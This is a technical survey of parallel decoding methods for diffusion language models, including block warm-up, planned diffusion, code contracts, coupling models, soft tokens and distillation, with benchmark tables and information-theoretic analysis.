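DiffusionGemma normally starts each block from pure noise, even though the previous block is already a good guide to its content. *One Block Ahead* (Shen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) has the model refine two blocks in each pass, the current one and the next. The next block can attend to the current one, but not vice versa. When the current block is finished, the next block, already partly refined, becomes the current one, and a new block starts after it. The method needs no training.

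Whether this saves time depends on two numbers. Let $\bar n$ be the passes a block normally needs, and suppose that each pass it spends warming up saves it $\alpha$ passes later. A block warms up for as long as its predecessor takes, so

$$n_{k+1}=\bar n-\alpha n_k,$$

which settles at $\bar n/(1+\alpha)$ passes per block. If a pass over two blocks takes $r$ times as long as a pass over one, the speed changes by a factor of $(1+\alpha)/r$. On an Nvidia GB300 chip, $r$ was 1.26, so the method pays only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.26.

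The result depends on what the next block keeps when it moves up. Unlike in masked diffusion, the tokens alone don't show how far a block has progressed, because random tokens look like any others. Shen and colleagues therefore carried over the self-conditioning signal and the denoising time, which sets the temperature, along with the tokens. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks.

| What the next block keeps | $\alpha$ | Change in speed | Accuracy (%) |
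|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | – | – | 84.1 |
| Tokens | 0.25 | −2.8% | 83.6 |
| Tokens and self-conditioning | 0.41 | +7.7% | 82.7 |
| Tokens, self-conditioning and time | 0.54 | +16.3% | 82.7 |
| Tokens only, with no self-conditioning during the warm-up | 0.02 | −19.9% | 84.1 |

When everything was carried over, 40% of a block's positions held their final tokens in its first pass as the current block, compared with 5% in ordinary decoding. The average number of tokens per pass rose from 15.6 to 22.3. Doubling the block size to 512 instead of carrying everything over raised the average only to 16.7 and cut the speed by 41%.

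Starting a block early speeds up decoding but lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. The early block is drafted from an unfinished predecessor, and the current block is still written without access to later text. Shen and colleagues also tried giving each of the two blocks access to the other, which could in principle let later text inform the current block. Accuracy fell to 80.3%, and decoding became 21% slower than normal. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the next block being close to noise while the current one is using it. DiffusionGemma was not trained with access to an unfinished later block, so a model trained for this might benefit more.

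## Writing an outline first and filling its parts in parallel

Block-by-block generation keeps distant parts of a text consistent by generating each part after the ones before it. If a model writes an outline first, it can fill in several distant parts at the same time, because each part can depend on the outline instead of on the other parts. The outline is made of tokens that every position can attend to. By contrast, the planners in DDPD and P2 only choose which positions to write or rewrite, and the planning tokens in Plan-Verify-Fill are words of the answer.

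### Why a plan can remove dependence

Suppose a travel itinerary is for Paris or Rome with equal probability, and its paragraphs on flights and hotels each name the city once. The two names have a total correlation of one bit, so a model that writes both in the same step produces mismatched cities half the time. If a plan already contains "Paris", both names are certain and the total correlation is zero.

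Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model*, derive how much a plan $z$ changes the total correlation of a set of tokens, given the visible text $c$:

$$\mathrm{TC}(X_R\mid c)-\mathrm{TC}(X_R\mid c,z)=\sum_{i\in R} I(X_i;z\mid c)-I(X_R;z\mid c).$$

The sum is the information the plan gives about each token separately, and the last term is the information it gives about all the tokens together. In the itinerary, the plan gives one bit about each name but only one bit about the pair, because the names are the same. The total correlation therefore falls by $1+1-1=1$ bit.

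The difference can also be negative. Suppose two ferries are each late with probability one half, independently, and the plan states only whether exactly one of them is late. The plan gives no information about either ferry alone but one bit about the pair, so the total correlation rises from zero to one bit. A model that wrote both ferries' status in one step would contradict the plan half the time. A useful plan states which ferry is late, leaving no condition for the parts to satisfy jointly.

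Information theorists have studied how much a plan has to contain. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace the question to Wyner, who asked in 1975 how much information a hidden variable must carry to make two other variables independent. The answer, called the common information, is also the size of the smallest shared input that lets two separate generators reproduce a joint distribution. When two paragraphs are written in parallel from one plan, the plan is that shared input, so it must contain at least the common information, which is one bit for the itinerary.

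*The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (Liu, Xu and Chen, 2010) extends common information to any number of variables and proves that adding a variable never reduces it. For example, the paragraphs on flights and hotels may share the dates, the paragraphs on hotels and restaurants may share the budget, and the paragraphs on restaurants and flights may share the traveller's diet. If these facts are independent of each other, the plan has to contain all three, even though each matters to only two of the paragraphs.

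A plan can also be a hidden variable instead of text, as in *Variational Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) and in the work of Hu and colleagues, who condition their model on a random vector. In either form, a short plan doesn't account for most of the dependence between words within a paragraph, so each paragraph still takes several steps.

### Planned Diffusion

Israel, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Planned Diffusion*, fine-tuned Dream to write a plan autoregressively and carry it out by diffusion, using the same weights for both. Generation works as follows:

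1. Write a plan from left to right, one token at a time. For each part of the answer, called a chunk, it gives a topic of at most three words and an approximate length.
2. Set out the planned number of masks for every chunk.
3. Fill all the chunks at the same time. In each pass, every unfinished chunk commits a token at the position with the lowest entropy.
4. If the plan ended with an end-of-text token, delete the tags and stop. Otherwise, write the next plan with the finished chunks in view.

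A "sync" tag in the plan marks the point after which text may need details from the chunks before the tag. In an example from *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026), a model must find the distance between the points (2, −2) and (10, 4). It can copy out the coordinates and recall the distance formula in parallel, but it needs both to compute the answer, 10.

To create training data, Israel and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash insert the tags into the responses in SlimOrca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Each word had to belong to exactly one chunk. They added up to ten padding tokens to each chunk so the model would learn to leave spare positions empty. The training loss combines an AR loss on the plan with the usual masked loss on the chunks.

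Plan tokens attend only to earlier text, while tokens in a chunk attend in both directions. In the standard version, chunk tokens can also attend to other chunks that the model is filling at the same time. A faster version with sparse attention removes the links between these chunks, so each chunk depends only on the plan and earlier text.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A language model compared each answer with one from the best AR version of the same model. The scores are win rates adjusted for length, so the AR version scores 50% by definition. Skeleton-of-Thought is an earlier method in which an AR model writes an outline and then expands its points in parallel.

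| Method | Seconds per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, one token per step | 154.1 | 52.6 |
| Fast-dLLM | 77.7 | 40.2 |
| AR | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| Planned Diffusion | 4.9 | 49.2 |
| Planned Diffusion, sparse attention | 3.5 | 44.6 |
| Skeleton-of-Thought | 3.1 | 40.7 |

The two versions of Planned Diffusion were 1.27 and 1.81 times as fast as the autoregressive model. Israel and colleagues report that the win rate dropped by 0.87% and 5.4%, respectively, although the difference between their scores is 0.83 points for the first version.

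Planned Diffusion needed an average of 160 sequential passes, compared with 367 for the AR model. The answers were of similar length, so it produced only about two tokens per pass. Running time fell by a smaller factor than the number of passes because each pass processes more positions and can reuse less of the cache. The sparse version was 22 times as fast as Fast-dLLM, but Fast-dLLM was 12 times slower than the AR model here. This is far from its usual performance and suggests an unfavourable setup, probably one that recomputed a long, mostly empty response in each pass.

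In a shorter training run, removing the topics from the plan halved the win rate, from 46.7% to 23.3%. Removing the sync tags lowered it to 43.0% and, surprisingly, raised the time per answer from 3.2 to 5.8 seconds. The predicted lengths worked well, since halving them or increasing them by half gave worse answers.

### A good list and a repetitive one

Lists suit this method. When asked about careers for students of development studies, the model first wrote an introductory line, followed by a sync tag. Its next plan allotted about 40 tokens to each of several topics, such as "UN orgs", "NGOs" and "CSR bodies". The model then filled in seven careers and a closing remark in parallel. The seven careers take about 40 passes this way, instead of about 280 at one token per pass. No career appears twice, because each chunk had its own topic. However, the plan could not prevent repetition within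 a chunk, and the first item lists "poverty, education, healthcare, and education".

A request for the best places in the United States to visit in November produced a poor answer. The plan's topics were "list part 1", "list part 2" and so on, which gave almost no indication of which place belonged in each chunk. New York City and Denver each appeared four times in a list of ten, and three items had the number 10. Jin explains that this was the sparse version, in which the chunks could not attend to each other, so the model filled each one with a likely answer. To avoid repetition, each chunk has to depend on what the others contain, as in the shuffling task of ParallelBench. A plan that named ten different places would have removed this dependence.

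### When the plan omits a shared fact

A plan with distinct topics can still leave out a detail that two chunks need. Suppose the plan for the itinerary lists only "flights" and "hotel", each with 30 tokens, and the model may choose Paris or Rome. The model commits one token per chunk in each pass. The table compares four ways of handling the city, assuming that the marginals are exact and that the model writes the city name in each chunk at a random step.

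| Method | Chance that the cities differ | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks can't attend to each other | 50% | 0 |
| Chunks can attend to each other | 1.7% | 0 |
| Sync tag between the chunks | 0 | About 30 |
| City included in the plan | 0 | About 1 |

If the chunks can attend to each other, the city names can clash only when the model writes both in the same pass. This happens one time in 30, and the names then clash half the time. The real rate could be higher because decoding by entropy postpones uncertain words, so the model may leave the city in both chunks until the end and fill in both in the same pass. Adding the city to the plan adds much less overhead than a sync tag, but the model has to predict that both chunks will need it.

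### Plans from a stronger model

A different model can also write the plan. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's AR model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem and added it to LLaDA's prompt. LLaDA needed no extra training. Plans worked best for mathematics when they combined a sentence on strategy with the key quantities, and for code when they gave only a strategy. St Sauver compared LLaDA with Llama 3.1 8B, an AR model of the same size. The table shows accuracy (%).

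| Benchmark | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | Llama | Llama with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

LLaDA gained twice as much as Llama on GSM8K and about ten times as much on HumanEval. St Sauver attributes this to diffusion models having to coordinate all positions at once, whereas AR models build coherence token by token. But Llama gained slightly more on MATH-500, and both gained 12.1 points on Countdown. On small Sudoku puzzles, plans barely changed LLaDA's accuracy with longer responses and lowered it with shorter ones.

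Other results suggest that most of the benefit came from the planner's reasoning rather than from better coordination. LLaDA generated two tokens per step in these tests. Without a plan, generating one token per step, which removes the factorization error, raised its GSM8K accuracy only to 79.3%. This increase was less than a third of the gain from the plan.

The planner's ability also mattered. Plans from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, raised accuracy to 82.3%, but plans from Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 74.0% and those from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 68.8%. LLaDA's own plans gave 74.9%, though they should have helped if LLaDA had lacked only coordination. Some of Sonnet's plans contained the correct answer, but St Sauver estimates this accounts for at most 1.4 points of the gain.

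St Sauver then damaged the plans in several ways to find out which parts LLaDA used.

| Text added to the prompt | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plan with the wrong strategy | 59.3 |
| Plan for a different problem | 71.0 |
| Right strategy, altered numbers | 74.5 |
| Nothing | 75.6 |
| Random tokens | 78.2 |
| Real plan with its words shuffled | 80.0 |
| Real plan | 86.9 |

A plan with the wrong strategy lowered the score by 16.3 points compared with no plan, so a bad plan can make a text consistently wrong. The plan's numbers clearly matter too, because altering them lowered the score by 12.4 points compared with the real plan, which is more than the real plan had raised it. St Sauver concludes that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy but not its numbers, based on a plan with altered numbers scoring only 1.1 points lower than no plan.

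LLaDA's attention patterns help explain why bad plans do so much harm. At the first step, when the response was all masks, the plan received 43% of the attention from the response positions, although it made up 24% of the text. Plans with the wrong strategy also received a larger share of the attention than their share of the text.

### Contracts between the parts of a program

Programs need more precise plans than lists do, because a function that calls `is_valid` fails if the function it needs is named `check_valid`. Shao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation*, therefore had a diffusion model write a "contract" before the program. Their system, SDDC, divides the program into units such as functions and methods, then writes them all in parallel.

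They start by splitting the error of a parallel step according to these units. If $Q$ is the set of positions written in the step and $Q_k$ the part of it in unit $k$, then

$$D\Big(p(X_Q)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i\in Q}\pi_i\Big)=\mathrm{TC}(X_{Q_1},\dots,X_{Q_K})+\sum_k \mathrm{TC}(X_{Q_k})+\sum_{i\in Q}D(p_i\,\|\,\pi_i).$$

The first term is the dependence across units, with each unit's tokens treated as a single variable. The second is the dependence within units, and the third is the error in the marginals. The formula follows from adding and subtracting each unit's joint entropy in the definition of total correlation.

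For example, suppose two units both contain the same city name, which is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". The four words have one bit of entropy each but only one bit together, so their total correlation is three bits. One bit is dependence between the units, and the other two are dependence between the words inside each unit. Writing one unit before the other would remove two of the three bits, because the city in the first unit determines both words in the second. Naming the city in the contract would remove all three.

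To reduce dependence across units, the contract lists each unit's type and size, the names it defines, and the names it uses. In one Sudoku program, an entry describes a function that defines `solve` and uses `is_valid`. Shao and colleagues automatically extracted contracts for training from about 16,000 existing programs. During generation, the model also writes the contract by diffusion.

On KodCode, a set of programming problems, Dream-Coder solved 25.8% with contracts written by diffusion and 22.1% with contracts written from left to right. Diffusion took 12.5 seconds per problem, compared with 9.1 for left-to-right writing. A faster diffusion schedule took 8.6 seconds and solved 21.7%, so the advantage seems to depend on the extra time.

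For dependence within units, SDDC uses a strict confidence threshold. In each pass, every unit commits one token plus any others with a confidence of at least 0.99. With exact marginals, each of these extra tokens adds at most

$$h(0.99)+0.01\log_2(V-1)$$

bits to an upper bound on the total correlation, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $h$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes. For a vocabulary the size of LLaDA's, this is 0.25 bits. At a threshold of 0.7, the corresponding figure is about 6 bits. In tests with Dream-Coder, the 0.99 threshold cut the number of passes for writing the units from 137 to 56, with no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 0.7 cut it to 14, but accuracy fell from 22.4% to 4.8%.

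To improve the marginals, SDDC places each unit's contract entry at the start of its masks and lets all the units attend to each other. Shao and colleagues tested these measures separately in a smaller experiment. "Labels" here means the contract entries plus training the model to leave spare positions empty.

| Labels | Units attend to each other | Problems solved (%) | Units that began with another unit's code (%) |
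|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4.2 | 32.3 |
| No | Yes | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| Yes | No | 13.3 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.2 | 0.0 |

In the SDDC test, once the units had labels, letting them attend to each other added only 0.9 points, or about two problems out of 240. This is some of the best evidence that parts of a text can be nearly independent given a good plan. In Planned Diffusion, where the plan contains only short topics, preventing chunks from attending to each other lowered the score by 4.6 points. But the two experiments measure different things, and scores in the SDDC test were low enough that other errors may have hidden a larger benefit from attention between units.

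The main results for Dream-Coder are below, with seconds per problem in brackets. The second column shows results for the same model fine-tuned on the same programs without contracts.

| Benchmark | Original model (%) | Fine-tuned, no contracts (%) | SDDC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KodCode | 12.5 (61.9) | 15.0 (9.7) | 24.2 (7.6) |
| ClassEval, tests passed | 22.6 (61.3) | 42.3 (10.4) | 48.5 (7.9) |
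| ClassEval, complete classes | 9.0 (61.3) | 7.0 (10.4) | 14.0 (7.9) |
| ClassEval-Pro, tests passed | 4.7 (123.6) | 19.6 (42.8) | 31.9 (16.5) |
| ClassEval-Pro, complete classes | 3.3 (123.6) | 1.3 (42.8) | 3.7 (16.5) |
| HumanEval Pro | 40.2 (39.4) | 26.8 (4.2) | 44.5 (5.1) |

SDDC was more accurate than the original model on every measure and at least seven times as fast. The comparison with the fine-tuned model shows that the training programs alone can't account for the gains. Writing the contract still took 4.5 of the 7.6 seconds per KodCode problem, so planning is now the slowest part.

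SDDC passed far more individual tests on ClassEval-Pro than the other methods, but it rarely produced a complete class that worked. Shao and colleagues note that its contracts contain names but not types or behaviour. Two units can therefore use the same function name, `schedule`, while one returns a list and the other is written to handle a dictionary. The same problem arises when the plan for an itinerary omits the city.

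## Building dependence between tokens into the model

A plan can coordinate distant parts of a text, but neighbouring words still depend on each other, and the decoder samples them separately. Some methods therefore add an output to the model that represents which tokens belong together. Soft tokens and distillation instead keep the separate sampling but make the model's predictions more certain beforehand.

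### Too many combinations to list

The most direct solution, outputting a probability for every combination of tokens, is impractical because there are too many combinations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two positions have $10^{10}$ combinations and four have $10^{20}$, whereas separate marginals for four positions take only 400,000 numbers. Even for two positions, a final layer with 4,096 inputs would need about 41 trillion weights, roughly 5,000 times as many as all of LLaDA, so a usable joint output has to be far more compact.

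### Multiplying the marginals by a coupling model

In Coupled Discrete Diffusion (CoDD), Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, combine the network's marginals with a small second model that scores whole combinations:

$$\hat p(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p_\omega(x\mid c)\,\prod_i \pi_i(x_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the network's prediction at position $i$, $p_\omega$ is the coupling model, $c$ is the visible text, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

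Suppose the network gives "New" 0.60 and "Los" 0.40 at one position, and "York" 0.45 and "Angeles" 0.55 at the next. Taking the most likely word at each position produces "New Angeles". If the coupling model gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of 0.5 each and all other pairs zero, multiplying each pair's probability by the network's probabilities for its two words gives 0.135 for "New York" and 0.110 for "Los Angeles". Dividing by their sum gives "New York" 55% and "Los Angeles" 45%, and no mixed name can occur.

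The coupling model is a hidden Markov model with 1,024 possible states at each position. A state that tends to produce "New" can lead to one that tends to produce "York", so the chain of states captures the dependence between the two words. This model is a kind of probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products whose exact totals take little computation. For 32 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, calculating $Z$ directly would mean summing $10^{160}$ terms. With the chain, moving from one position to the next takes about a million multiplications, plus the work of comparing each state's words with the network's predictions.

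CoDD draws a sample as follows:

1. Run the diffusion network once to get the marginals.
2. For each state at each position, calculate how well its words match the marginal there.
3. Combine these values along the chain to get $Z$ and the probabilities of the states.
4. Draw a sequence of states, then draw a token from each state, weighted by the marginal.
5. Commit some of the tokens by a rule such as confidence, and return the others to masks.

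The tokens are independent once the states are fixed, so the last draw is still fast. Another version draws the tokens one at a time but runs only the small coupling model between draws.

Li and colleagues left LLaDA and Dream unchanged and trained only the coupling model, which took about three GPU hours. The coupling model added 4% to 5% to Dream's running time and 3% to 13% to LLaDA's. The table shows accuracy (%) without and with CoDD. LLaDA used confidence to choose positions, and Dream used entropy.

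| Model and benchmark | 256 steps | 128 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 71.3 → 72.6 | 64.2 → 65.9 | 32.4 → 34.7 |
| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 36.0 → 41.0 | 31.6 → 33.8 | 12.6 → 15.8 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 34.8 → 34.0 | 17.0 → 23.8 | 5.4 → 7.2 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 71.3 → 74.8 | 56.2 → 67.0 | 34.0 → 56.4 |
| Dream, MATH-500 | 32.2 → 36.8 | 21.8 → 25.8 | 10.8 → 18.2 |
| Dream, MBPP | 47.2 → 47.4 | 36.2 → 36.6 | 24.2 → 27.8 |

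The largest gain is 22 points, for Dream on GSM8K, but it falls to 16 points when compared with the best ordinary decoding rule, which reached 40.1% with 64 steps. Most of the other gains are below five points, so the coupling model recovers only part of what fast decoding loses.

CoDD's coupling model covers only 32 positions at a time and uses the same parameters at every stage of generation. When at least 80% of the text was masked, CoDD gave real text a lower probability than Dream alone did. Li and colleagues therefore switch the coupling model on only after the share of masked tokens falls below a threshold, so the earliest steps run without it.

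Two earlier methods, from 2024, relied on additions that require more computation. *Discrete Copula Diffusion* (Liu, Broadrick and colleagues, 2025) takes the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence, from an AR model and combines it with the diffusion model's marginals. Energy-based diffusion, proposed by Xu, Geffner and others, instead corrects the separately drawn tokens using a score for the whole sequence.

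### Letting the context choose the combinations

Which tokens belong together can depend on text far outside a window of 32 positions. *Learning to Couple* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a line of code that sorts a list and returns one item, with the sorting direction and the item's index left blank. To return the smallest number, the program can sort in ascending order and take the first item, or sort in descending order and take the last. To return the largest, it needs one of the other two combinations. If both styles are equally common, each blank's marginal distribution is the same for both tasks, and only a comment elsewhere in the program determines which pairs are correct.

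Their system, Codpula, lets the diffusion network adjust the coupling model at each step. If $W$ is the table of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to the next, the adjusted table is

$$W_t=\mathrm{RowNorm}\big(W\odot(G_t\otimes \mathbf{1}_{32\times 32})\big).$$

The network outputs $G_t$, a grid of 32 by 32 positive numbers called gates. Each gate multiplies a group of 32 by 32 entries in $W$, and RowNorm rescales each row to sum to 1. About a thousand gates therefore adjust about a million probabilities. Codpula also trains the diffusion network through the joint distribution, so the network learns marginals that work well with the coupling model.

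The coupling model can also decide which tokens to commit together. For each proposed token, Codpula computes

$$\delta_i=\big|\log p(\hat x_i\mid \hat x_{-i},c)-\log p(\hat x_i\mid c)\big|,$$

the change in its log-probability when the other proposals become visible. It commits the tokens with a small $\delta_i$ and delays the others. Unlike PUNT, it needs no extra passes of the large network, because it queries only the coupling model. The rule is cautious, since it delays tokens that support each other as well as tokens that conflict. For "New York" drawn from two equally likely cities, $\delta_i$ is 0.69 nats for both words, so a strict limit would write only one of them even though they fit.

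The next table gives GSM8K accuracy (%) for LLaDA-2.0-mini, which has 16 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the usual masked loss. The last row comes from a decoder that needs no training and spreads the positions it writes in parallel evenly across the block.

| Method | 2 tokens per step | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.3 | 68.6 | 36.7 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.7 | 69.2 | 19.9 | 1.1 |
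| CoDD | 71.6 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 4.2 |
| Codpula | 81.4 | 75.3 | 57.9 | 12.7 |
| Spread-out positions | – | – | 60.3 | 8.5 |

At two tokens per step, ordinary fine-tuning gives nearly all of Codpula's gain. At eight, ordinary fine-tuning makes the model worse, while Codpula improves it by 21 points. This is good evidence that the joint output matters when many tokens are decoded in one step. However, spreading the positions apart worked slightly better at eight tokens per step, presumably because distant tokens depend on each other less. At 16 tokens per step, even Codpula solved only about one problem in eight.

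Shao and colleagues used the gates only with Dream and SDAR, so the LLaDA results don't measure the benefit of context-dependent coupling. With Dream on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, adding gates raised accuracy from 32.9% to 41.5% at four tokens per step but lowered it from 31.7% to 29.9% at eight. Gates also raised accuracy from 33.5% to 45.7% at one token per step, where no tokens are decoded together, so some of the gain must come from better marginals.

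CoDD's results were also less consistent in these experiments. With Dream on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 75.5% to 77.9% at two tokens per step but lowered it from 20.5% to 14.8% at eight. Shao and colleagues used confidence instead of entropy to choose which positions to decode, so a coupling model's benefit seems to depend strongly on the decoding rule.

In one of their examples, the models had to convert two thirds of 9,300 pennies to dollars. At eight tokens per step, LLaDA calculated 6,300 pennies and answered 63. CoDD calculated the correct 6,200 pennies but dropped a digit and answered 6. Codpula gave the correct answer, 62.

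Codpula makes each pass 3% to 8% slower. Shao and colleagues report that it still reached the original model's accuracy 2.95 times as fast on AIME 2024 with LLaDA-2.0-mini and 4.02 times as fast on MBPP with Dream. On AIME, part of the speed-up comes from shorter answers. At four tokens per step, the average answer shrank from 7,871 to 4,081 tokens, and the time per question fell from 411 to 164 seconds.

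### A small AR model inside each block

An AR model can also represent the dependence between nearby tokens. Hersche, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, add Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to Dream-Coder. Their system, CoDiLA, divides the text into blocks of two, four or eight tokens. Each step works as follows:

1. Dream-Coder predicts a marginal for every masked position.
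2. For each position, CoDiLA averages the AR model's token vectors, weighted by the marginal.
3. The AR model reads the averaged vectors of a block and writes its tokens from left to right.
4. CoDiLA does this for up to ten masked blocks and commits the one with the lowest average entropy.

When the AR model reaches the second blank of a city name, it has already written "New", so it can choose "York". Unlike adaptive parallel decoding, CoDiLA can complete blocks in any order.

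The table shows accuracy on HumanEval, with tokens per second in brackets. The last two columns give the share of answers from which the test program could not extract any code.

| Tokens per step | Dream-Coder (%) | CoDiLA (%) | No code, Dream-Coder (%) | No code, CoDiLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4 (9) | – | – | – |
| 2 | 54.9 (19) | 68.9 (18) | 18 | 4 |
| 4 | 24.4 (37) | 51.8 (33) | 38 | 13 |
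| 8 | 5.5 (74) | 29.9 (60) | 70 | 16 |

Qwen3 scored 35% on its own, so CoDiLA's results with blocks of two and four tokens can't come only from the small model's programming ability. Using Qwen3 versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters brought no consistent gain. The fall in unusable answers also suggests that CoDiLA mainly repairs syntax. CoDiLA still lost more than 20 points of accuracy at four tokens per step. Letting it commit only part of a block when the AR model was uncertain brought accuracy back to the one-token level, at more than twice the speed.

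The averaged vectors give the AR model several candidates at each position. When it received only the most likely one, accuracy with blocks of four fell from 51.8% to 36.6%. Hersche and colleagues argue that the model needs the full marginals, but it scored 56.1% in the same test with the five most likely tokens, so a short list may be enough.

CoDiLA secures local rather than global coherence because the AR model receives only the marginals for its own block. In the sorting example, these marginals are the same whether the program needs the smallest or the largest number. The AR model can't determine which pairs are correct because it doesn't receive the comment that specifies which number is needed. Hersche and colleagues acknowledge that the AR model has to apply a fixed coupling or infer one from the marginals.

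When CoDiLA writes several blocks at once, it doesn't capture the dependence between them. A theorem in the CoDiLA paper shows that even an ideal version would remove only the total correlation within blocks, not the correlation across them. In one coding test, CoDiLA scored 39.3% with a single block of eight tokens and 31.2% with two blocks of four written together. It can also still finalize a conclusion before the text that should support it.

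### Passing probabilities to the next step

Masked diffusion normally discards its predictions for every position it leaves masked. Soft tokens keep them. In Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2026), *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the vector for an unfinished position becomes

$$e=(1-\lambda)\,e_{\text{mask}}+\lambda\sum_{v\in\text{top-}k} p_v\,e_v,$$

a blend of the mask's vector and those of the $k$ likeliest tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ grows as the prediction becomes more certain, and three trainable numbers control how fast. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning follows the same principle.

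Because the input now contains the model's own predictions, training takes two passes. The model predicts the masked tokens in the first pass, then learns in the second from text containing those predictions as soft tokens. This fine-tuning improved Dream and Dream-Coder on several programming benchmarks, especially with few decoding steps.

Kawamura and colleagues made soft tokens work without training. They found that the mask's vector is almost perpendicular to the average vector of the likeliest tokens. If two perpendicular vectors have equal lengths, a straight blend of them is shorter than either, by about 30% at the midpoint. The model never saw such inputs in training, so they instead rotate the mask's vector towards the average and keep its length constant.

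To test whether soft tokens restore consistency, Kawamura and colleagues used 70 short prompts with two to four blanks, such as a choice between New York and San Diego. They built a reference by having the same model fill the blanks one at a time and averaging its joint predictions over all orders. They measured the reverse divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ from the parallel prediction $q$ to this reference $p$, which is large when $q$ gives probability to combinations that are unlikely under $p$.

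| Model | Masks only | Straight blend | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 2.20 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 2.03 | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 2.73 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Dream | 4.27 | 4.11 | 1.76 |

Soft tokens therefore made the predictions more consistent, although the model still drew each token separately. A further experiment suggests that soft tokens did this by favoring next tokens supported by all the likely candidates. The model's next prediction was closer to a multiplicative average of the predictions it would make for each candidate, which requires such support, than to the ordinary average expected if a soft token merely preserved uncertainty.

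Suppose each blank leans towards New York with probability 0.60, and either word of a city's name raises the other's probability to 0.99. Leaving the mask's share of the soft token aside, an ordinary average keeps "York" at 0.60. A multiplicative average raises it to

$$\frac{0.99^{0.6}\,0.01^{0.4}}{0.99^{0.6}\,0.01^{0.4}+0.01^{0.6}\,0.99^{0.4}}\approx 0.71.$$

If the same happens at both blanks, another round raises the probability to 0.88. The chance of a mixed name falls from 48% to 21%, because the model assigns more probability to New York at both blanks.

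Soft tokens also improved accuracy on most benchmarks. At four tokens per step, Dream's score on HumanEval rose from 17.7% to 32.3%. On GSM8K, LLaDA-2.0-mini's score rose from 49.8% to 54.2% at eight tokens per step, but LLaDA's stayed at 36.8%. The consistency test covers only very short texts, so it doesn't establish how much of these gains comes from better agreement between tokens.

### Distillation into fewer steps

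Distillation trains a student model to produce in a few steps what its teacher produces in many. *dParallel* (2025) trains a model to assign high probability to its own answers at earlier steps, so that a confidence rule can commit more tokens per step. This training lowers the entropy bound on total correlation, so less dependence between tokens can be lost when they are sampled separately.

Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Tokens*, describe a method from Google DeepMind called discrete moment matching distillation (D-MMD). It needs an auxiliary model that learns to predict the student's tokens, much as the teacher predicts real ones. Each round of training works as follows:

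1. Give the student a damaged text and draw all its missing tokens at once.
2. Damage the result again, though less than before.
3. Have the teacher and the auxiliary model predict the missing tokens.
4. Raise the student's probability for tokens that the teacher favours more than the auxiliary model does, and lower it for the others.

If the student often generates "New Angeles", the auxiliary model learns to predict "Angeles" after "New". The teacher predicts "York", so training pushes the student away from "Angeles". When the auxiliary model and the teacher make the same predictions for every damaged text, the student's distribution matches the teacher's.

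A student that draws its tokens separately can achieve this only by becoming nearly certain at each position. If it received the same fully masked input every time, it would then always write the same city. D-MMD therefore adds random noise to the input of its masked models. The noise can lead the student to New York in one run and Los Angeles in another, with both words of the name almost certain in each run. The noise works like the one-bit plan for the travel itinerary, except that this plan is random and is never written out.

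Image experiments support this explanation. With four steps, adding noise to the input lowered the average entropy of the student's predictions from 1.26 to 1.01 and improved FID from 151 to 22.3. The predictions could be more certain at each position because the noise supplied the variety.

Di4C, an earlier distillation method, instead outputs a mixture of several sets of marginals. Hoogeboom and colleagues object that the number of sets needed grows exponentially with the number of dependent groups. For ten independent city names with two options each, a mixture needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets to cover every valid text. A chain of hidden states, like the one in CoDD, avoids this growth by allowing a separate choice at each name.

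For text, they trained on web pages and generated 1,024-token samples. Besides generative perplexity and the entropy of each text's words, they measured how differently GPT-2's parameters would change if it were trained on generated text instead of real text. This "gradient moment" is zero for a perfect generator. The table shows results with all tokens allowed and with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens.

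| Generator | Steps | Gradient moment | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, all tokens | 256 | 0.672 | 85.9 | 5.59 |
| D-MMD, all tokens | 16 | 0.558 | 67.7 | 5.57 |
| D-MMD, all tokens | 4 | 0.719 | 66.1 | 5.44 |
| Teacher, top-p | 256 | 0.275 | 22.5 | 5.13 |
| D-MMD, top-p | 16 | 0.236 | 17.2 | 5.00 |
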